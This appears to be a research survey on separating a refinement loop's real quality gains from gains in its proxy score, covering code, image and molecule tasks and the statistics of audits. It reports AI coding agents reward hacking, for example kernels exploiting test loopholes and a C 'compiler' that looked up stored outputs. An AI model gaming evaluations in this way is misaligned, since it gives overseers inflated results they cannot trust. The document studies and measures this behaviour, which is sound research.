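
The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), gives an average speedup of 3.13× on 200 KernelBench tasks. After the researchers excluded tasks with known loopholes, the average was 1.49×. Some of the fake speedups were between 50× and 120×, and a single fake 120× among 200 tasks raises a simple mean by about 0.6×.

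The averages of 3.13 and 1.49 cover different tasks, because Lange and colleagues dropped the contaminated tasks without rescoring them. Both averages are also speedups relative to PyTorch, whereas the loop's contribution is relative to the first working kernel, before the evolutionary search began. Subtracting one average from the other therefore doesn't give the change in proxy bias. The paper does show that most of the headline gain depended on flawed tasks. Lange and colleagues replaced them with a benchmark that tests each kernel with several inputs and initial settings, on which their loop reached speedups of up to 2.5×.

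*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own system on 59 problems with Sakana AI's published archive of about 30,000 kernels. Before the comparison, the researchers reviewed the fastest supposedly correct kernel in the archive for each problem. If it gamed the evaluation or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

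### Kernel-Bench and ALE-Bench

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study by the SpecBench team, examines how common this is when the cases are not chosen for being embarrassing. Three language models (Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude-Opus-4.5) each spent 100 steps improving programs. At each step the model edited a program and ran a public evaluation, and a tree search used the scores to choose among versions. The study then scored the results with a private evaluation that the loop had never used. It ran every combination of task, model and setting three times.

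On 43 tasks from KernelBench, the study's public score was the speed of the kernel alone, and its private score was the training speed of a whole neural network with the kernel installed. On ten tasks from ALE-Bench, which covers problems such as packing and scheduling that need good approximate solutions, the public score used a limited set of test instances and the private score used the full hidden set.

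In 73.8% of the Kernel-Bench optimizations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones, the public score improved but the private score did not. On Kernel-Bench, the problem grew as the loop ran, from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. These last two figures are described in the abstract as the percentage of reward hacking, but in the main text as the gap between the success rate on the proxy and the success rate on the real task. The second definition would help explain why the figure ends at 57.8% and not near 73.8%, because any tasks that improved only on the private score would narrow the gap without reducing the share of hacked tasks.

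These percentages count tasks, so they do not measure what share of the gain was false. Suppose a loop makes three of four kernels 5% faster on the public score with no private improvement, and makes the fourth 3 times as fast on the public score and 2.9 times as fast on the private one. The hacking rate is 75%, yet about 88% of the total measured gain is real. If instead one kernel has a fake 50× speedup and the other three have real speedups of 1.5×, the hacking rate is only 25%, but nearly all of the measured gain is false.

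The study's "hacking gap" is the improvement on the proxy minus the improvement on the real task, each relative to the baseline. Its results show that a model can hack fewer tasks and still have a larger average gap. Without any attempt to discourage hacking, GPT-5.1-Codex hacked the smallest share of Kernel-Bench tasks (70.5%) but had the largest average gap (0.959). Claude-Opus-4.5 hacked the largest share (84.0%) and had the smallest gap (0.696).

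The Kernel-Bench hacking rate probably overstates how often kernels exploited a flaw in the test. If an operation takes up 5% of training time, a kernel that honestly doubles its speed makes training only 2.6% faster. Timing noise can hide a gain that small, and the study counts a kernel as hacking if its private speedup is 1.0× or lower, or if it fails when installed in the full network. Either result is a good reason to doubt that the kernel helps in practice, so the private score is a sensible estimate of quality, but it is weaker evidence that the kernel exploited the test.

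The researchers also had the model review its own history for signs of reward hacking. On Kernel-Bench, a review after every improvement in the public score lowered the hacking rate from 78.5% to 59.1%, and random reviews with a 15% chance per step lowered it to 61.5%. Random reviews with a 10% or 20% chance did not lower it. On ALE-Bench, a review after every improvement raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. These results are too erratic for self-review to replace a second measure.

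### SpecBench

ALE-Bench's hidden instances resemble its visible ones, but SpecBench's hidden tests are designed to differ from its visible tests. In each of SpecBench's 30 tasks, an agent builds a whole system from a written specification. The systems range from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible suite has 59 tests on average and checks features one at a time, while the held-out suite has 93 on average and checks features in combination. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a held-out test may need both in one query. The specification requires the combinations to work, and a reference program passes both suites.

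Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate, which is what this report calls the proxy bias of the final program. To find how much the visible pass rate overstates the loop's contribution, we also need the gap for the first program the agent wrote.

Almost every agent ended with a nearly perfect visible score, while held-out scores varied widely. The gap between the two scores tended to be larger for bigger systems, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. No run on a task under 10,000 lines had a gap above 21 points, but some on tasks over 25,000 lines reached 100. Length predicted the gap only roughly, with an $R^2$ of 0.21. Weaker models also had larger gaps than stronger ones.

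The researchers paired the agents with three kinds of outer loop. Linear keeps revising one program and returns the last version. Autoresearch also revises one program but keeps the version with the best visible score. AIDE is a tree search that expands the highest-scoring version. No loop was consistently safest. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points with all three. Codex had its best held-out score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch. OpenCode, an open-source agent that the team ran with several models, had its largest gap with AIDE.

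Longer search did not close the gap either. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started fairly small and rose in later steps, so their visible gains overstate what those steps added. Under Autoresearch, the typical gap stayed roughly flat, so the visible gain in a typical run was about equal to the loop's real contribution, even though the visible score overrated the programs themselves. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap was large throughout and often grew.

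Showing the agent more tests did not consistently narrow the gap between its visible and held-out scores. Zhao and colleagues added tests of feature combinations to the visible suite, then tests about as hard as the held-out ones, and left the held-out suite unchanged. With the combination tests, the gap on the SQL database task fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the change amounts to about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely moved on several others. The held-out score is more informative than the gap here, because harder visible tests can shrink the gap just by lowering the visible score.

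### Exploitation or failure to generalize

A program can pass simple tests and fail complicated ones because the complicated ones are harder. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as a sign that the agent gamed the proxy, but when they inspected the programs, they mostly found features that worked separately and failed together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a join. Deliberate exploits, such as a C "compiler" that looked up stored outputs, were rare. Lack of ability also explains the larger gaps of weaker models and the mixed results of adding tests at least as well as gaming does. An agent that was only exploiting missing tests should have improved once it had them.

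The corrected contribution counts only the rise in the held-out score, so the cause of the gap between the visible and held-out scores does not affect it. Exploitation, as defined here, does not require intention. If later steps raise the visible score by patching features one by one while the held-out score does not change, the loop has raised the proxy through a systematic error, which is that the visible suite never checks combinations of features.

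A 40-point gap in the final program isn't evidence of exploitation by the loop if the first draft had the same gap. Such a gap is also poor evidence that a model is inclined to cheat. Exploitation and lack of ability need different remedies, because better tests can remove an exploit but can't give the model an ability it lacks.

Separating the two causes requires examining the answers. On the 145 well-posed problems in EvilGenie, nine solutions from the three commercial agents passed all visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Gabor and colleagues reviewed flagged cases by hand and judged four of the nine to be honest attempts that missed an edge case or ran too slowly, three to be partial shortcuts, and two to be clear reward hacking. All nine programs were faulty, but counting every hidden-test failure as reward hacking would have misclassified the four honest attempts.

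### Swapping the verifier in image generation

Images have no test suite, so loops that improve them usually optimize a trained scorer, and the available checks are mostly other trained scorers. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies this with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. Since the starting noise largely determines the image, a loop can use best-of-N selection, which tries many starting points and keeps the result that a scorer, or verifier, rates highest.

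"Verifier hacking" is the term used for what happened when a classifier chose the images. The classifier rates each image separately, so selection favored a narrow set of images that were easy to recognize. As the search grew, the variety of the output collapsed, which no score for a single image can measure.

Ma and colleagues used three verifiers for images made from written prompts. An aesthetic predictor rates visual appeal and does not use the prompt, CLIPScore rates how well the image matches the prompt, and ImageReward predicts human preferences more generally. They also used an ensemble, which picks the image with the best average rank across all three. They generated images for 200 prompts, choosing each from 96 candidates, and scored the chosen images with every verifier and with a separate language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

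| Verifier that chose the image | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Language model grader (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single image) | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Each verifier's score rose most when that verifier chose the images. Scoring the same images with the other verifiers shows how much of the gain remains. Images chosen for aesthetics gained 0.59 on the aesthetic score but almost nothing on ImageReward, and they matched their prompts slightly less well. Images chosen by CLIPScore scored somewhat lower on aesthetics. Selection by ImageReward improved every score, and the gains on the other measures are better evidence of a real improvement than ImageReward's own rise from 0.97 to 1.58.

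Agreement between verifiers can also come from shared errors. ImageReward was trained partly on ratings of how well images match their prompts, so it may share some of CLIPScore's mistakes, and part of its rise to 1.22 when CLIPScore is used for selection could reflect those mistakes rather than better images. T2I-CompBench, a benchmark for images with several objects and attributes, includes CLIPScore in its score for complex prompts, so that score is not an independent check on a loop that optimizes CLIPScore.

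The grader averages ratings of accuracy to the prompt, originality, visual quality, internal consistency and emotional resonance. It therefore scores the images chosen for aesthetics above the single images, even though the chosen images match their prompts slightly less well. That ranking is reasonable if the task is to make an appealing picture, but not if the task is to draw what the user asked for, which only the accuracy rating measures.

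A larger search with a different kind of image model gave similar results. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) used a model that builds each image in 13 stages, so the loop can discard poor candidates early. With 390 candidate images and the aesthetic verifier, the aesthetic score rose from 6.06 to 7.75, while CLIPScore fell from 0.71 to 0.67. On a separate test of compositional prompts, choosing the best of 195 images by aesthetic score lowered accuracy on textures from 0.61 to 0.58 and on spatial relations from 0.26 to 0.23.

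The same test shows that a better verifier can matter more than a larger search. ImageReward raised the spatial score by 0.01, to 0.27, while LLaVA-OneVision, a model that can reason about images and text, raised it to 0.36 with the same number of candidates. A verifier that doesn't register whether the giraffe is on the left or the right can't select for its position, even with more candidates. ImageReward was slightly better on textures, scoring 0.74 against 0.72.

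Riise and colleagues also claim that search helps their model more than it helps diffusion models. Part of their evidence compares scores from the same verifier that guided each search, so it compares naive contributions. The claim also holds on the compositional benchmark, where mostly different models score the outputs. There, search added 11.3 points on average to their model's score and 5.7 to that of the diffusion model used by Ma and colleagues.

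### Control scores in molecule design

Drug researchers use similar loops to design molecules. A trained scorer predicts whether a molecule will act on a target protein, and a generator searches for molecules that score highly. Laboratory tests would be the natural second measure, but they are slow and expensive. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz and colleagues used separately trained scorers instead.

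Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, describe and re-examine that experiment. Renz and colleagues divided a set of tested molecules in half and trained three scorers of the same type. The first, trained on one half, guided the loop. The second, the model control, was trained on the same half with a different random seed. The third, the data control, was trained on the other half. A molecule that exploits a quirk of the first scorer should score lower on the model control, and one that exploits a quirk of the first half's data should score lower on the data control.

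As the loop ran, the optimized score rose while both control scores lagged behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues took this as evidence that the generators were exploiting biases in the scorer.

Langevin and colleagues pointed out that the scorers' outputs for highly rated molecules might have differed before any optimization. To check, they compared the scores on a held-out 10% of the data and on close chemical relatives of those molecules. For the protein EGFR, molecules that scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the first scorer scored less than 0.2 on the data control. The researchers used this existing difference to predict how far the control scores should lag during optimization, and the actual scores did not fall below the predicted range. The failure did not appear on new tasks where the scores agreed beforehand.

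This is a good argument that the generators are not at fault, though Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't proof. Even so, the optimized score can't be relied on to measure the gain. If a scorer overrates ordinary molecules near the top of its range, a loop that moves toward the top will increase the proxy bias even if it finds no unusual molecules.

The control score may also be wrong. The original datasets had between 667 and 842 molecules each, and one had only 40 active molecules, about 20 for each half. A scorer trained on so few examples may give a low score to an active molecule that looks unfamiliar, in which case the data control would underestimate the loop's contribution. Renz and colleagues also recommended stopping the search when the control scores stop rising. This is a sensible safeguard, but the control then helps choose the final molecules, so a third scorer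 or a laboratory has to measure the result.

### A loop with a small overstatement

Exploitation is not inevitable. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had strong language models write harnesses for weaker ones. A harness is a program around a model that rewrites questions, checks the format of answers and sometimes answers directly. The questions were about what characters in a story know, believe or want. The strong model could test its harness on 195 sample questions and revise it any number of times. The researchers then scored the final version on 3,900 questions.

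Across 57 harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, accuracy on the full set averaged 76.3%, compared with 48.8% without a harness. The best accuracy on the 195 questions averaged only 2.1 points higher than accuracy on the full set, and the two were closely correlated ($r = 0.96$). If the unaided model does about equally well on both sets, the naive contribution is roughly 29.6 points and the corrected one 27.5.

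The full set appears to include the 195 sample questions, since the sizes of the four benchmarks add up to exactly 3,900. This hardly matters, because removing that 5% would only raise the average overstatement from 2.1 points to about 2.2.

Several features of the setup kept the overstatement low. The sample questions were a random 5% of the full set, so a harness that did well on them by following general rules would do well on the rest. The strong models also tested their harnesses only about five times each, partly because the instructions rewarded using fewer tests. Picking the best of five equally good harnesses on 195 questions could overstate the score by up to about 3 points through luck alone, so the 2.1-point overstatement leaves little for exploitation to explain.

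Because the sample and the full set come from the same benchmarks, comparing them won't reveal a shortcut that works equally well in both. BigToM has such a shortcut, since the answer often depends on whether the character saw a change happen. The best harnesses turned this cue into a rule and scored close to 100%. In the runs that recorded how each answer was produced, code answered about 94% of BigToM questions without consulting the weaker model. The gain is real if quality means accuracy on BigToM. To measure the ability to work out what people believe, Qian and colleagues would need stories in which the cue gives the wrong answer.

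## Estimating the corrected contribution from a limited number of quality checks

Some quality measures, such as a hidden test suite, can be run on every answer. Others require an expert to read each answer or a laboratory to make each molecule, so a team may manage only a few hundred checks. The proxy can score everything, but its scores can't replace the missing checks. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for language models trained against an automatic checker. The full record of answers and verdicts has the same distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, so no monitor that uses only this record can distinguish the two cases. A small number of real checks can distinguish them, and the proxy scores may then make the estimate more precise.

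### Auditing both answers to the same problems

An audit here means measuring the quality of one answer. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the single pass and the loop on every problem, and record the proxy score of both answers.
2. Pick some of the problems at random, without looking at the scores.
3. Audit both answers to each of these problems, preferably without telling the auditor which is which.
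4. Average proxy minus quality over the audited answers, separately for the single pass and the loop. This gives two estimates of proxy bias.
5. Subtract the difference between these estimates from the naive contribution over all problems.

Suppose the proxy passes 60% of single-pass answers and 85% of loop answers, so the naive contribution is 25 points. The team audits 200 pairs, in which the proxy's pass rates happen to be the same as overall:

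| | Right, passed | Right, failed | Wrong, passed | Wrong, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 99 | 11 | 21 | 69 |
| Loop | 130 | 6 | 40 | 24 |

The single pass is right on 110 problems (55%) and the loop on 136 (68%). The proxy bias is therefore 5 points for the single pass and 17 for the loop. Subtracting the 12-point difference from the 25-point gain measured by the proxy leaves a corrected contribution of 13 points.

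The precision of this estimate depends on how much the change in bias, calculated separately for each problem, varies across problems. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{200}$, or about 3.5 points, and audit noise alone gives a 95% interval of about ±7 points. The loop probably adds between 6 and 20 points. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take nearly 1,070 audited pairs.

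Auditing both answers to the same problem helps because the proxy often makes the same mistake on both, and these mistakes cancel in the difference. In this example, auditing 200 single-pass answers and 200 loop answers to different problems would take the same amount of auditing and give an uncertainty of about ±8.3 points.

A team that already has quality labels for its single-pass answers still needs to audit the loop's answers separately because, as Wahi notes, selection can make rare errors common. Applying the single pass's bias to both scores subtracts the same number from each, giving 55% and 80%. The scores are still 25 points apart, so the 12-point error remains.

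### Prediction-powered inference

The paired audit is a case of the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). This method (PPI) combines a small set of trusted measurements with a much larger set of predictions. It averages the predictions, then uses the trusted measurements to estimate how far off that average is. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for means, which they call the "difference estimator".

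For a refinement loop, the prediction is the change in proxy score on a problem, $\Delta P$, and the trusted measurement is the change in quality, $\Delta Q$. With $N$ unaudited problems and $n$ audited ones, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Delta P_j \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\Delta P_i-\Delta Q_i\right) \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_{\Delta B}^2}{n}+\frac{s_{\Delta P}^2}{N}},$$

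where $s_{\Delta B}$ and $s_{\Delta P}$ are the standard deviations of the change in bias and the change in proxy score. The second term under the root covers the chance that the unaudited problems are unrepresentative. If the loop in our example never turns a pass into a fail, $s_{\Delta P}$ is 0.43, and having 2,000 unaudited problems widens the interval only from ±6.9 to ±7.2 points.

For large samples, the interval is valid no matter how bad the proxy is, as long as the audits are random and the predictions are made independently of the audit data. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) emphasizes the independence condition. A team that retrains its reward model on the audit labels therefore needs new audits.

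Even when the corrected estimate is valid, the proxy may not make it more precise. We could ignore the proxy and average the change in quality over the audited pairs. Suppose the loop corrected 38 of the 200 answers and spoiled 12, a net gain of 13 points. The interval from these audits alone is ±6.7 points, slightly narrower than the ±6.9 that includes the proxy. The proxy correction helps only when the change in bias varies less from problem to problem than the change in quality does.

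Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the proxy an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\overline{\Delta Q}_{\text{audited}} + \lambda\left(\overline{\Delta P}_{\text{unaudited}} - \overline{\Delta P}_{\text{audited}}\right).$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method, and setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the proxy. With many unaudited problems, the best $\lambda$ is the covariance of $\Delta P$ and $\Delta Q$ divided by the variance of $\Delta P$. In our example this is 0.47, and the interval shrinks to ±6.1 points. If $\Delta P$ and $\Delta Q$ have correlation $\rho$, using the proxy is equivalent to having up to $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many audits. Here $\rho$ is 0.42, so 200 audited pairs with the proxy give about the same precision as 242 without it.

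The gain in precision can be smaller in practice. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared successive versions of coding agents, using language models to judge whether each code change fixed a reported bug and the project's own tests as the reference. The statistical problem is the same as ours, with the old version in place of the single pass and the new one in place of the loop. With 80 audited tasks, the average interval was 14.9 points wide using the tests alone, 19.8 with the original PPI and 14.2 with PPI++, so PPI++ narrowed the interval by only about 5%. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so only a minority of tasks carry information about the difference, and the judges weren't very good at detecting it (the median correlation was 0.21). I expect similar trouble with a heavily exploited proxy, because many of its gains have no matching gain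 in quality.

Confirming a small improvement therefore takes many audits. Li calculates that detecting a 5-point difference in performance on future tasks with 80% probability, when the two versions' outcomes differ on a quarter of tasks, takes about 778 audited pairs without a judge and 613 with a judge whose correlation is 0.46. When the same data are used to set $\lambda$ and compute the interval, very small audits also make the interval too optimistic. In Li's simulations on the coding tasks, nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference 89.5% of the time with 20 audited tasks and 94.4% with 160. Li suggests 40 audited tasks as a rough minimum.

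### Correcting the scores of a model judge

When the proxy is a language model that passes or fails each answer, there is another way to correct it. Let $q_1$ be the share of right answers that the judge passes and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it fails. The pass rate $P$ and the true share of right answers $Q$ then satisfy

$$P = JQ + (1-q_0), \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q = \frac{P+q_0-1}{J}, \qquad J = q_0+q_1-1.$$

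$J$, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s to estimate disease rates from imperfect tests, and adds a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in $q_0$ and $q_1$. The method works even if the share of right answers differs between the labeled answers and the ones under evaluation, as long as each of the judge's two error rates is the same in both sets.

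If the error rates are also the same for the single pass and the loop, the naive contribution is only $J$ times the real one. With $J = 0.6$, a 20-point improvement appears as 12 points.

Exploitation breaks this assumption. In our example, the proxy passes 21 of the single pass's 90 wrong answers (23%) but 40 of the loop's 64 (63%). If we apply the single pass's error rates to the loop's 85% pass rate, we get an estimate that 92.5% of the loop's answers are right. The "corrected" contribution is then 37.5 points, further from the true 13 than the naive 25. The loop's pass rate is 16.3 points higher than its true quality would produce at the single pass's error rates, and dividing by $J = 0.67$ increases the error to 24.5 points.

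*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that any estimator using one set of error rates for both systems suffers the same $1/J$ amplification. In a test on biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's $J$ was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

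Li found the same problem when reusing an old agent's error rates for its successor. The correction made 59 of 60 comparisons worse and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Estimation noise explains part of this increase, since dividing by a small $J$ also amplifies noise, but the increase was much smaller for simulated judges with constant error rates. Li also found that the judges were more likely to accept a failed code change if it came from a more capable agent, even on the same task. These agents weren't optimizing against the judges, so a loop could raise the judge's error rate just by making its wrong answers more convincing.

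Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose testing whether a correction carries over to a new system before relying on it. They fit a curve that converts judge scores into expected quality on one system's answers, then audit a few answers from each new system to see whether the average error is still zero. The correction carried over to three variants of a chatbot but overestimated the quality of a fourth, which was designed to be unhelpful. The test is sensible, but a small audit can easily miss an error of several points. An audit large enough to rule that out would already include most of the quality checks needed to estimate the loop's bias directly.

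### High scorers and rare exploits

Auditing only the highest-scoring answers gives the wrong average, even though exploits should be among them. Suppose the team in our example audits only answers that pass, and finds that 17.5% of the passing single-pass answers and 23.5% of the passing loop answers are wrong. Subtracting this 6-point difference from the naive contribution gives 19 points, but the correct figure is 13. The two percentages are calculated over different groups of problems, and neither includes the right answers that the proxy failed.

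The team can sample problems unequally if every problem has a known, nonzero chance of selection and each audited problem is weighted by one over that chance. A problem with a 1% chance counts a hundred times, so very small chances make the estimate unstable. Unequal sampling also doesn't always narrow the interval. When Li sampled more heavily from tasks on which the judge's two verdicts differed, the interval was 15.0 points wide, compared with 14.2 for ordinary random sampling with PPI++.

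Even a perfectly random audit can miss rare exploits. Suppose one kernel in 200 has a fake 100× speedup, which raises the measured average from a real 1.5× to about 2×. An audit of 200 kernels has a 37% chance of including none of these exploits. The audited kernels would then look consistent, so the interval would be narrow and wrong. Finding no exploits in 200 audited kernels is compatible with an exploit rate of up to about 1.5%.

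With pass/fail scores this matters less, because one problem can change the total by only a small amount. For unbounded scores, a good design is to audit every extreme score and a random sample of the rest, then combine the results from the two groups in proportion to the groups' sizes. The team should define "extreme" using only the proxy scores, before seeing any audit results. Reporting the median or the average logarithm of the speedups also reduces the influence of extreme scores, though these measure something slightly different from the average speedup.

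### Choosing a stopping step and measuring its gain

Quality can peak and then fall as a loop runs, as Khalaf and colleagues show for best-of-N, so it makes sense to use audits to decide when to stop. But if the step is chosen for its high audit result, its audited gain will be too high on average, through the same optimizer's curse that affects proxy scores. Suppose ten stopping steps are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the best-looking step will appear, on average, about 5.4 points better than it is. Auditing the same problems at every step correlates the errors, and a correlation of 0.75 reduces the inflation to about 2.7 points.

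Sample splitting is the simplest remedy. The team chooses the step using half of the audited problems and estimates its contribution from the other half. With 200 audited problems, 100 remain for the estimate, and the interval widens from ±7 to about ±10 points. The choice of step is also less reliable because it uses less data.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, developed ways to use all the data for both purposes. Their conditional method accounts for the fact that we report an estimate only because it beat the others. Suppose two versions of a loop, audited on separate sets of problems, have estimated contributions of 13 and 12 points, each with a standard error of 3.5. We would have reported the first version only if its estimate exceeded 12, so the corrected estimate is the true contribution that would make 13 the median of such estimates, which is about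 5 points. If the runner-up had scored 3 instead of 12, the correction would be negligible, because the first version would almost certainly have won.

The conditional method becomes very imprecise near ties. In the 13-versus-12 case, its 95% interval runs from about −32 to 19 points. A projection interval avoids this by being wide enough to cover all the candidates at once, which gives 13 ± 7.8 for two versions and about ±9.8 for ten, but it is unnecessarily wide when there is a clear winner. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid. They first compute a projection interval at a stricter confidence level, then apply the conditional method within it, so the result can never be wider than that interval. However, the hybrid guarantees its coverage only on average over possible winners, not for each one separately.

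These methods can outperform ordinary sample splitting statistically. A newer one, from *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), gets shorter intervals than existing approaches by adding a little randomness to the choice of winner. But all of these methods require knowing how the selection worked. A team that looked at the audits, changed a prompt, dropped a bad setting and then picked a step can't easily describe its selection rule, though it can still use fresh audits. A team can also avoid the problem by choosing the stopping step from proxy scores alone, so that the audits play no part in the selection.

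### Reporting the result

The main result should be the difference in quality rather than the share of the naive gain that was real, because calculating the share means dividing by a number that may be close to zero. In our example, the share is 13/25, or 52%, and dividing the interval by 25 gives a range of about 24% to 80%. If the naive gain were only 2 points, an audit error of ±7 points would become ±350 percentage points. When the denominator is itself an estimate, it may even be zero or negative. In Li's study, 24.6% of the resampled datasets had at least one judge whose estimated $J$ was zero or below, which left the correction undefined.

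A useful report gives the proxy and audited scores for both answers, the corrected difference with its interval, and the number of audits. Our example could be reported as follows: "The proxy pass rate rose from 60% to 85%. We audited both answers to 200 randomly chosen problems, and quality rose from 55% to 68%. The corrected contribution is 13 points (95% interval 6 to 20)." Readers can use these figures to calculate the proxy's bias for each answer and see whether it overrated the loop more than the single pass.

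The report should also state how the team selected the problems and whether it used the audits to choose a version or stopping step. Fiedler asks evaluators who correct a judge's scores to report the judge's error rates for each system and the sources of randomness the interval covers. None of the intervals above accounts for mistakes by the auditor. In Li's study, most of the judges accepted some code changes that had failed the tests. A separate language model, given the official fix, disagreed with the test result for 23% of a sample of these changes. That model can be wrong too, but this result is a reason to have a second auditor recheck some answers, especially where the proxy and the first audit disagree.

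## Removing, stopping and altering individual steps

The corrected contribution is one figure for a whole loop. It doesn't tell us which steps produced the gain, or whether the score that guides the loop had much to do with it. A step ablation can, by rerunning the loop with a step removed, stopped early or altered. Each kind of change answers a different question:

| Intervention | What it isolates | What can distort the result |
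|---|---|---|
| Read out the answer after every step | When the answer reaches its final quality | Intermediate states that the output layer never learned to read |
| Stop early | What the later steps add to the answer the user gets | A stopping rule that uses the true answer |
| Delete a step and rerun the rest | What the step changed, including its effect on later steps | Later steps that recreate what was deleted |
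| Replace the score with shuffled or constant values, with equal compute | What the score adds beyond extra attempts | Useful information left in the replacement |
| Swap in another scorer | How much the result depends on one scorer | Errors that both scorers share |

Every version needs a quality score as well as a proxy score. In the earlier coding example, the visible pass rate rose from 60% to 90%, while the hidden pass rate reached only 65%. If the halfway version already passed 75% of the visible tests and 65% of the hidden ones, the second half of the revisions raised only the proxy score. Both halves would seem equally useful if judged by the visible tests alone, because each raised that pass rate by 15 points.

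### Reading out the answer after every step

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a network with 7 million parameters that solves grid puzzles by passing an internal state through the same small block several times. In each puzzle, the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and apply it to a new grid. We can measure what each repetition adds, even though the repetitions don't optimize an observable score. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo et al., 2025) tested a public version of TRM on 400 puzzles, decoding an answer after every repetition and comparing it with the correct grid.

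Accuracy was 38.25% after the first repetition, 40.38% after the second, 40.13% after the third and 40.50% after the fourth. Training used four repetitions, and continuing to six did not change accuracy. The repetitions after the first therefore added 2.25 points, or nine puzzles.

The 38.25% came from a majority vote over the system's answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, with colors swapped or grids rotated, rather than from a single pass through the network. The system voted this way at every depth. In a separate comparison with the full number of repetitions, accuracy was 40.00% with voting and 29.25% with a single attempt at the unaltered puzzle. Voting added 10.75 points, far more than the later repetitions did. The repetitions might add more without voting, because voting may fix some of the same mistakes.

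TRM receives an identifier for each puzzle, which it converts into a learned list of numbers. In a third ablation, Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the identifiers with a blank or random one, and accuracy fell to zero. They suggest that the identifier retrieves behavior specific to the puzzle, but they did not check this by examining the network's internal states. All of these results come from one trained version of TRM, which uses four repetitions, while the strongest model in the original TRM paper uses six.

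Looped transformers are language models that apply the same layers several times before predicting each token. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) read out the predictions of one such model, Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times. After the third loop, the model's top prediction matched its final one for 92% of tokens. This figure measures only agreement between loops, so it doesn't show whether the fourth loop's changes are improvements.

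Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, tested several rules for stopping early on the smaller Ouro-1.4B. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, rules that stopped after an average of about three loops lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 points. The fourth loop therefore seems to improve benchmark accuracy a little.

### Stopping at an untrained depth

These readouts work because Ouro's training required a usable prediction at the end of every loop. Readouts between those points are much less reliable. One layer before the end of the fourth loop, the top prediction matches the final one for only 71% of tokens, compared with 92% at the end of the third loop, 47 layers earlier. The model probably stores its intermediate results in a form that the output layer can't decode until the loop ends, rather than making the prediction worse for almost the whole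 loop and repairing it in the last layer.

Stopping a network at a depth it wasn't trained for can break it, which makes the missing steps look more valuable than they are. Mokhtari, Haddadi and Rezaii (2026), in *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling*, trained a model to fill in missing words. It represents each missing word as a list of numbers and refines that list in six steps. Each step pulls the list toward an average of nearby words, then uses a second network to correct it. The model's accuracy was 38% with all six steps, 36% with five, 28% with four, 15% with three and 6.4% with two (the paper's text gives this last figure for one step, but its table gives it for two).

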